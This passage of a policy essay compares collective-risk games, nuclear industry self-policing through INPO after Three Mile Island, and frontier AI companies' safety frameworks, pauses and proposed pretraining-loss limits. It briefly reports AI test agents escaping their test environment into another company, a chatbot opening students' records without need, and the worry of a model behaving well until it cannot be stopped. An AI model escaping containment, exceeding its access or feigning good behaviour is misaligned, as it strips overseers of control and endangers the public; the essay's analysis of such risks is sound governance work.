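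Each version of the game had 25 groups. In two versions, the players first heard that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens and then, after five rounds, that it was about 150.

| What the players knew about the threshold | Total used to measure success | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 80% |
| 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 150 | 28% |
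| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 150 | 36% |

Where the threshold was uncertain, the researchers counted the groups that reached the middle of the range. A group that reached it exactly had only about an even chance of escaping the loss, so these percentages are not the chances of escaping it.

With the higher threshold, uncertainty lowered the success rate, as usual, from 64% to 28%. With the lower one, the study did not reproduce the effect on contributions. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Fewer of them reached 100 tokens, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues think the range was probably too narrow to matter. Their model predicted that a fully cooperative group would give about 119 tokens when the threshold was uncertain and 100 when it was known, and the groups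 behaved much as predicted. Uncertainty therefore does not always undermine cooperation, and it may even give cautious players a reason to contribute more.

More than a third of the groups that had to reach 150 tokens failed even though they knew the exact threshold. To reach it, each player has to give 30 tokens and keeps 10. A player who gives nothing and lets the group fail keeps 4, while one who gives 30 to a group that fails anyway keeps 1. Giving a full share is therefore the better bet only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the others give theirs. A smaller contribution requires less trust in the others. With a threshold of 100, each player has to give only 20, and a chance of one in nine is enough.

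The warnings made players give much more in the second half, but the groups that received them were no more likely to reach 150 tokens than those that had known about the range of 100 to 200 from the start, partly because little time was left. A group that had given 60 tokens by half-time, about what the model predicted for fully cooperative players, needed another 90 and could give at most 100 in the remaining rounds, so nearly everyone had to give the maximum every time. The warnings did seem to help groups reach the easier goal of 100 tokens, since at least 90% of those that received one did so.

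### Local punishment in a computer model

If fear of the catastrophe is too weak to make people contribute, they need another reason, such as the threat of punishment. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) modelled institutions that punish free riders and found that people would do better to set up many small ones than a single global one. They presented this as support for a polycentric approach to climate change.

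In the model, 100 players meet in groups of four. Contributing costs a player 10% of their money, and a group needs at least three contributors. If it has fewer, there is some chance (the "risk") that everyone in the group loses all their remaining money. Contributors can also volunteer another 3% to pay for punishment. If a quarter of the players volunteer, anyone who did not contribute is fined 30%. Players tend to copy others who are doing better than they are, and sometimes switch at random.

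At least 25 of the 100 players have to volunteer to pay for a global institution before it can fine anyone. Until then the volunteers get no benefit from paying, so others are unlikely to copy them. If enough players happen to switch at random, the institution starts working and the free riders soon disappear. But then there is nobody left to punish, and contributors who do not pay for the institution are 3% better off than those who do. Volunteers gradually drop out until the institution closes, and the free riders come back.

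With local institutions, one volunteer in a group of four is enough for the group to punish free riders. Some groups can therefore do so even when volunteers are rare in the population, and cooperation can survive in those groups and spread from them. At a risk of 20%, groups met their target 0.05% of the time with a global institution and 56.6% of the time with local ones. At a risk of 50%, the figures were 95.3% and 97.6%, because the danger alone made most players contribute.

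Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, replaced the fines with rewards for contributors and raised the local success rate at 20% risk to 99.87%. The budget for rewards in their model is unlimited, which real institutions could hardly match. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, provide some evidence from human players, who cooperated more when they worked towards local goals than when they had a single global one.

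The 2013 model is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that would affect the whole planet, because each group of four faces its own disaster. If one group misses its target, its members may lose everything, but players in the other groups keep their money. This describes separate fisheries much better than a shared atmosphere or an AI system that could harm everyone. Later work has kept this assumption. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), a group that misses its target still risks only its own money.

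Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the small groups as places where countries can agree on modest short-term goals that add up to a solution. This works for emissions, since each target a group meets reduces the total, but not if one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose the 100 players form 25 groups, each of which succeeds independently 97.6% of the time, the best result in the 2013 model. The chance that all 25 succeed is only about 54%. The researchers also expect the advantage of local institutions to disappear as the groups grow, because an institution for a group that includes everyone is global.

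The global institution in the model also lacks a sovereign's power to tax people who would rather not pay. It depends on volunteers and closes when they stop paying. The model fairly represents a UN body that relies on voluntary contributions, and it gives good reason not to expect much from one. It does not show how a world authority with the power to tax would perform.

### Central monitoring by an authority that already exists

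A central authority does much better in a model where the players don't have to create it. *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (He, Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) places players on a grid, where each belongs to five overlapping groups that draw on common resources. Contributors put one unit into each of their groups, and free riders put in nothing. A central institution inspects the groups at random, and contributors can pay to report free riders. The institution fines offenders 1.6 units.

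Without monitoring and reports, cooperation often collapsed. With them, it could spread to the whole population, but slightly weaker monitoring could mean much more cheating. In one version, where fines depended only on inspections, some free riders survived when the chance of detection was 73.9%, but none did when it was 74%. At that level, a free rider saves one unit and can expect to pay almost 1.2 in fines.

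He and colleagues leave out the cost of running the institution. In their model, the institution also never closes, takes bribes or favours a powerful player, and each group's resources are again its own. Their result therefore assumes an authority that everyone already obeys, which is the hardest thing to get between countries. The 2013 model starts with no authority and makes a global one hard to create. The two models do not really contradict each other, because a central monitor can work very well once it exists, but local ones may be easier to start with.

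### From students to states

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies, of which 92 used only students. Just 21 recruited people with a particular connection to the problem, such as climate policymakers or workers in affected industries. The stakes are also usually small. In the British experiment, players earned an average of £18.73 for about 25 minutes, according to its *Supplementary Materials* (2026).

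Experiments with students can still show whether an incentive matters. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to groups at random and varied only what they knew about the threshold and the loss, so differences in wealth, culture or political system cannot explain why some groups succeeded and others failed. The British results suggest that the effect of uncertainty is not limited to German students, though it depends on the details of the game. Martin and colleagues think threshold games match treaty negotiations fairly well, since in those a few parties make pledges towards a common limit. But the experiments do not show that governments can cope with uncertainty of 3% but not 7%.

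Governments have advantages that the students lacked. The Magdeburg players could exchange only numbers and bought their chips once, while diplomats can talk for years, watch what others do and respond. In the 1992 experiment on covenants, groups that talked face to face before every round got most of the way to the best result without any fines. Governments can also restrict trade with a country that refuses to join, which these games did not allow.

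One disadvantage of these games is that all the players in the main experiments had the same money and faced the same loss, while a rich country may have less to fear from warming than a poor one that did little to cause it. The players also acted only for themselves, while governments answer to people at home. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected someone to play for them. They often chose people who contributed little and made others make up the shortfall, which is harder to do when every country has chosen the same kind of negotiator.

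In most of the games, players also have to give something, while governments and companies often have to stop doing something profitable. Martin and colleagues cite an experiment by Janna Cloos and others in which allowing players to take from the fund seemed to make the target harder to reach. In the laboratory, the experimenter is also honest about the threshold. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts the spread of AI among these problems, points out that misinformation can also create uncertainty. A company that wants to keep building a dangerous product has a reason to keep the threshold in dispute.

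The most important limitation of these games for AI may be that they add up all the contributions, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. That is not true of dangers that resemble the island's sea wall. Even in these more forgiving games, and with a known threshold, two of the 200 Magdeburg players broke their word badly enough to make two of the 20 groups fail.

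## Nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island: firms that police one another

On 28 March 1979, the crew of one power station harmed the whole American nuclear industry, much as one bad player had harmed each of the two failed groups in Magdeburg. A valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and throttled the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted. Hardly any radiation escaped, but the owner lost a reactor that had been in service for three months, and the clean-up cost about a billion dollars.

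The accident also hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered expensive changes at existing plants. Owners of the country's 70 or so reactors realised that the public would judge all of them by the worst, and that another accident could close them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this predicament. Rees interviewed more than a hundred people and described appalling safety practices before the accident and an extraordinary change after it.

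The utilities were also tied together financially. Since 1975, the federal Price-Anderson Act had required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant in the country cost more than that plant's own insurance would cover. The commentator Devanney thinks that Three Mile Island made the utilities notice that they were insuring each other. They already knew about the shared liability, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the law had been in force for four years before the accident without leading them to police each other.

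In September 1977, the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake with the pumps. Their reactor was running at low power, so no harm resulted. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the mistake could be disastrous, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. After the accident, a commission appointed by President Carter urged the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

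### How INPO inspects its members

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The inspectors watch operators at work, interview staff and managers, and look for the habits behind recurring faults. INPO has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Many inspectors have run reactors themselves, so they know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and those on loan take what they learn back to their own plants. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

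INPO gives each plant a confidential grade, which in the 1980s ran from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. Once a year it gathers the industry's chief executives privately and shows them the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive who might shrug off a small fine has to watch people he has known for years see his plant ranked last. They have a reason to care about the ranking, because an accident at his plant would hurt their companies too.

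INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which ones could happen elsewhere and sends the lessons to every member. Inspectors later check whether plants have acted on the lessons. Such a system could have passed the 1977 warning from Ohio to Pennsylvania.

Utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, according to Trout. INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, partly because federal rules require every plant to carry insurance against damage to its own site.

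Confidentiality helps staff speak frankly with inspectors, but it prevents the public from checking the results. A group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued for copies of INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them secret. Around Los Angeles, by contrast, the watermaster published every user's pumping figures.

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to hide trouble as well as prevent it. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence damaging to both companies began to come out. Trout writes that other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

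### Peach Bottom: asleep in the control room

The best record of INPO putting pressure on a member is a letter of 11 January 1988 about Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent it to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, and set out more than three years of warnings. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC later that month.

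INPO's inspectors had reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and Pate told the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The inspectors counted 431 shortfalls on that visit, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group. INPO inspected the plant more often than usual. After an error with the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power, Pate met the company's leaders and complained that the company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants. The company responded with improvement plans, and in late 1986 INPO raised the grade by one step.

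On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered a Philadelphia Electric Company plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional, had tipped off the NRC after telling the company's managers without result. INPO had repeatedly criticised supervision at the plant, but Pate's chronology does not mention the sleeping until after the shutdown.

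The company blamed the operators. In August Pate told the board committee that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvement was unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were bothering him with problems when he had just reorganised the company. In December, after one refusal and a long argument, the company let INPO read its interviews with staff. At least one interviewee described an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

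In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held top management responsible. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, Peach Bottom's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), and the chief executive left the same year. Trout says INPO had both men removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Pate's letter, at least, was not leaked, since Austin handed it over as Pate had asked.

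INPO's penalties rose gradually, much like those in the villages Ostrom studied. Pate began with private criticism, then used low grades and extra visits, and turned to the board, the insurer and the regulator only when these had failed. INPO had understood the company's problems early, but more than two years of private pressure did not change how the company ran Peach Bottom, and the plant kept operating throughout. The NRC could make ignoring those problems expensive. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million by the time the NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

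### How much safer, and who deserves the credit

American reactors have improved a great deal by most measures. A typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980, less than twice a year by 1990 and less than once a year by 2000. Workers' average radiation exposure fell sharply over the same period. Reactors also spent much less time offline, which raised their output from 56% of its potential in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

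INPO deserves some of the credit. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But over the same period, the NRC put permanent inspectors in plants and required better control rooms and emergency procedures. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits such reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the safety culture to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to challenge the experts.

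Later gains had other causes too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets and bringing them under fewer owners had raised their output by about 10%. Every American utility with a reactor joined INPO, so researchers can't isolate its effect by comparing members with nonmembers. INPO probably made a real difference to training and to learning from mistakes, which the NRC largely left to it, but nobody can reliably measure how much.

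Fewer shutdowns also do not prove that a catastrophe has become unlikely enough. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the true risk were one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years, there would still be a 5% chance of going that long without one. At that rate, a country with 95 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years.

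### What the inspectors missed

The country came close to a serious accident in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor's lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and the plant's staff had seen the rusty deposits it left.

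Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had found the hole. The NRC knew that plants of this design were prone to cracks and had considered ordering Davis-Besse to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the plant run until February 2002. Its own inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had influenced the decision. INPO and the NRC were supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but a second inspector adds much less than the first if both rely on the same records and trust the same managers.

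Outside the United States, peer inspection was weaker. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, it sent teams of experienced operators to its members' plants, but less often. It gave no grades, and it had no insurer comparable to NEIL behind it. Its reviewers concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to whether the design suited the site.

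The Fukushima plant in Japan was vulnerable because of its site. Its owner, TEPCO, was a member of WANO. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, while the plant's defences assumed less than six, but managers asked for further study. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 15 metres flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a weak position to make TEPCO spend money on an unproven danger, because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

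WANO's members then agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered design and emergencies. Nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for years, and Germany sped up its withdrawal from nuclear power. American operators had watched one another closely for three decades, but they had no similar influence over TEPCO, whose accident damaged their prospects too.

### Why it worked as well as it did

Several conditions helped INPO, and most of them existed before it did:

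- **Few operators, all of them known.** INPO has 22 members, including every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. Nobody can run a power reactor in secret.
- **Slow-moving plants.** A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, so an inspection is still useful a year later.
- **Little direct competition.** In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that officials approved. A utility lost no customers by teaching another how to avoid an accident.
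- **Safety that paid.** Camacho quotes an INPO executive, Jeff Place, who puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.
- **A shared reputation.** People who were frightened by one reactor tended to distrust all of them.
- **A survivable first accident.** Three Mile Island was bad enough to scare the industry but left it in business.
- **A regulator.** Bad publicity among colleagues might not move a stubborn company, but the NRC could close its plant.

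Some of these conditions are now weakening. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactors, and many of their founders come from Silicon Valley. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers, Camacho reports. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

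The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chairman defends by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That is risky if the culture depends partly on the inspections. Trout cites an argument by Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees that the constant threat of stricter regulation helps sustain the industry's self-regulation.

### An INPO for artificial intelligence

AI companies have at least one of the motives that drove the utilities. Tangermann reports in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* that their chief executives worry a Chernobyl-style disaster would turn the public against the whole industry. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, calls the companies hostages of one another and offers nuclear self-regulation as a blueprint. But he also writes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may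 feel compelled to follow. The utilities did not face this pressure, because a utility that skimped on safety in 1979 could not take its neighbours' customers, as an AI company might by skipping months of testing.

Trout offers the most detailed version of the idea. The government would require AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual insurer that they owned together. The insurer would inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Because policyholders elect a mutual's board, rivals would gain some say over each other's conduct. The government's approval could protect them from antitrust law when they cooperated on safety.

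This would also address what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning developers each judge independently whether a powerful model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, which is the same problem as the island's sea wall. Letting competitors vote on each other's plans could give them a chance to stop a mistaken release.

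However, Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance cover, and nobody can insure against human extinction. He responds that precautions against large accidents should also reduce the risk of the very largest, to the extent that they share causes. This seems right for a model that helps criminals attack a power grid, since small and huge attacks exploit similar weaknesses, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

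Trout also sees no reason why AI companies should wait for a disaster before organising themselves, but his own history of the Price-Anderson Act suggests they might, since the utilities did. A near miss might also prompt them to organise, if people hear about it. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records unnecessarily. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody recorded it. She adds that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that its test agents had broken out of their test environment and into another company, Hugging Face. INPO's system for sharing incidents may be the easiest part of the model to copy, because it does not require companies to agree on how dangerous AI is.

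Most published criticism concerns self-regulation in general. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with its main rivals on a standards body, and the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies took the American regulator of brokers as their model, not INPO. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the record of finance that such bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight, and the Peach Bottom case supports both arguments.

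*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four settings for governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation as the weakest. Three of the 20 measures it considers fail under self-regulation because they need a trusted outsider to certify companies' claims. The rating assumes that companies have no independent certifier, and the paper accepts that a consortium with independent auditors could do better. Some of this criticism would therefore not apply to an AI version of INPO if its inspectors were independent enough of the companies paying them.

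The comparison with nuclear power has critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they stress include the speed of AI development, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of agreement about the dangers. More than two years passed between INPO's first serious warning about Peach Bottom and the shutdown, enough time for an AI company to replace its best model several times. Inspectors on loan from a rival AI company would also see valuable secrets, which was a much smaller worry for utilities running similar reactors in different states.

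An AI body would also have to deal with holdouts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body that the other companies were discussing, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). A utility that stayed out of INPO would have trouble insuring its reactor, but an American company does not need a licence or catastrophe insurance to train a powerful AI model.

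## Frontier AI companies: safety frameworks and agreements among competitors

An American company can train a powerful AI model without anyone's permission, so it writes most of its own rules for doing this. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, set out these rules in safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known ones. Each framework lists abilities that would be dangerous without safeguards, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The company tests new models for these abilities and promises that if it finds one, it will add protections such as filters or stronger security against theft.

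*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes one kind of test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The testers then compare how many in each group succeed. Suppose 10 in 100 succeed unaided. If 12 in 100 succeed with the model, most people would see little danger, and if 60 do, most would want safeguards. The company decides at what point between those results safeguards are needed.

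Testing also gets harder as models improve. A model that fails a simple hacking test is not an expert hacker, but one that passes every available test could be capable of much more than the tests measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies rely on evidence of what a model cannot do when they justify releasing it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it applied stricter protections without proof that the model needed them.

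### The promise to stop, and what became of it

Sixteen companies, including one from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Nobody had the power to check or punish them. By the deadline Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, which it finished in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied, and no institution was responsible for settling the dispute.

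Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Developers then began to make their promises depend on what their rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025, but promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that one company's security measures are worth much less if others don't adopt them.

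These clauses have the opposite effect from West Basin's contingent contract, in which each signature made it safer for the next party to sign. When a company promises to be careful unless a rival is careless, the most careless developer gains some influence over everyone's standards.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The third version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

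The argument against pausing alone has some force. If any developer can cause the catastrophe, a pause by one reduces the risk from that developer but not from the least cautious one. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after a share offering that raised $81 billion, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as people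 intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to such work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

The companies gave something up by making these decisions, so it would be wrong to dismiss their safety policies as publicity. But each company chose the length of its own pause and could end it at any time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). If he is right, pauses of a few weeks will be too short.

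### A shared limit and the argument over how to measure it

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first main stage of training. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which for this model would be 1.39.

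*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for industry-wide limits on how far developers lower a model's pretraining loss, a measure of its prediction error. It argues that most of what a model can do comes from pretraining. Developers would stay above each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki published OpenAI's own loss figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

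OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea a week later. They would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

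Nobody can monitor a limit unless the parties measure it in the same way. The water users of Raymond Basin fought over who should pump less, but they agreed on what an acre-foot was and could read it from a meter. Loss has some of the same appeal because it is a single number that a company can calculate before releasing a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete.

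Companies do not yet measure perplexity in the same way. OpenAI measures it on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), while Anthropic uses its own data and units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral body could fairly easily prepare one set of texts for all companies to use.

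They worry more about cheating. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. A company could cheat less obviously by making its model merely bad at predicting Z. If one word in a thousand contained the letter and the model gave each of those words a probability of one in a trillion, its loss would rise by almost 0.03. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch such tricks. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether a company had changed its training method to cheat or because the new method was better.

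Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's losses and setting out a more basic objection. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's models by loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures:

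| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan thinks a safety limit needs to cover the most a model can do, while a model's loss tends to show only the least. Such a limit could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

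Kaplan would combine a capability score with direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This covers more of the danger but gives the parties more to argue about. A capability score is also available only after the company has built the model, and it stops being informative once the model has passed the hardest tests.

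Computing power is another candidate, since outsiders can partly estimate it from chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some kinds of training, especially in reasoning, add far more capability than others for the same computing power. Faisal reports another problem. On the day of Kaplan's reply, an Anthropic co-founder revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

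Both companies may be sincere, but the choice of measure affects them differently. A limit hinders most the developer that relies most on the kind of training it restricts, and outsiders lack the data to work out which developer that is.

Larsen and colleagues also note that a limit on pretraining would not stop researchers from finding better methods. If each year's discoveries are worth 20 points of capability and companies leave them unused for six months, a company that then breaks the limit can move ahead by 10 points almost at once. If they wait a year, it can move ahead by 20. In West Basin, a user who exceeded his share gained only the extra water he pumped that year, whereas the reward for breaking an AI agreement would grow the longer everyone kept it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like to limit progress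 in training methods as well.

### The eight principles applied to AI companies

Ostrom did not write her principles for competing corporations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) adapts them for communities that share data, models or computing power. Frontier developers share a margin of safety, which is harder to see and which any one of them could use up. Even on a generous reading, they meet about half of the principles in part and none completely.

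1. **Clear boundaries.** Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and everyone knows who they are. But they have no agreed membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. None of the six is Chinese. People from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for ways to check companies' safety commitments, though it does not represent the companies' positions. Newcomers will also keep arriving as costs fall, much like new nets at Mawelle.

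2. **Rules that suit conditions and share costs fairly.** Each company can fit its framework to its own products. But whoever is careful bears the cost of being careful. OpenAI described its September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost", and no rival compensated it.

3. **A say for those affected.** The companies write and revise their own rules. In Törbel, the people who voted on the pasture rules were the people who would go hungry if the pasture failed. An AI company that accepts a risk of catastrophe accepts it on behalf of billions of people who have no vote.

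4. **Monitoring.** This has improved most. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had deep access to Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR did have the right to tell readers about the removals. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also promises to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with about the same access as its own risk staff. They will be there by invitation.

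5. **Penalties that rise by degrees.** The companies have no agreed penalties for one another. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public, and it published one some weeks later. That was a mild first penalty of the kind Ostrom found in villages, but individuals imposed it, and they had no stronger penalty to use next.

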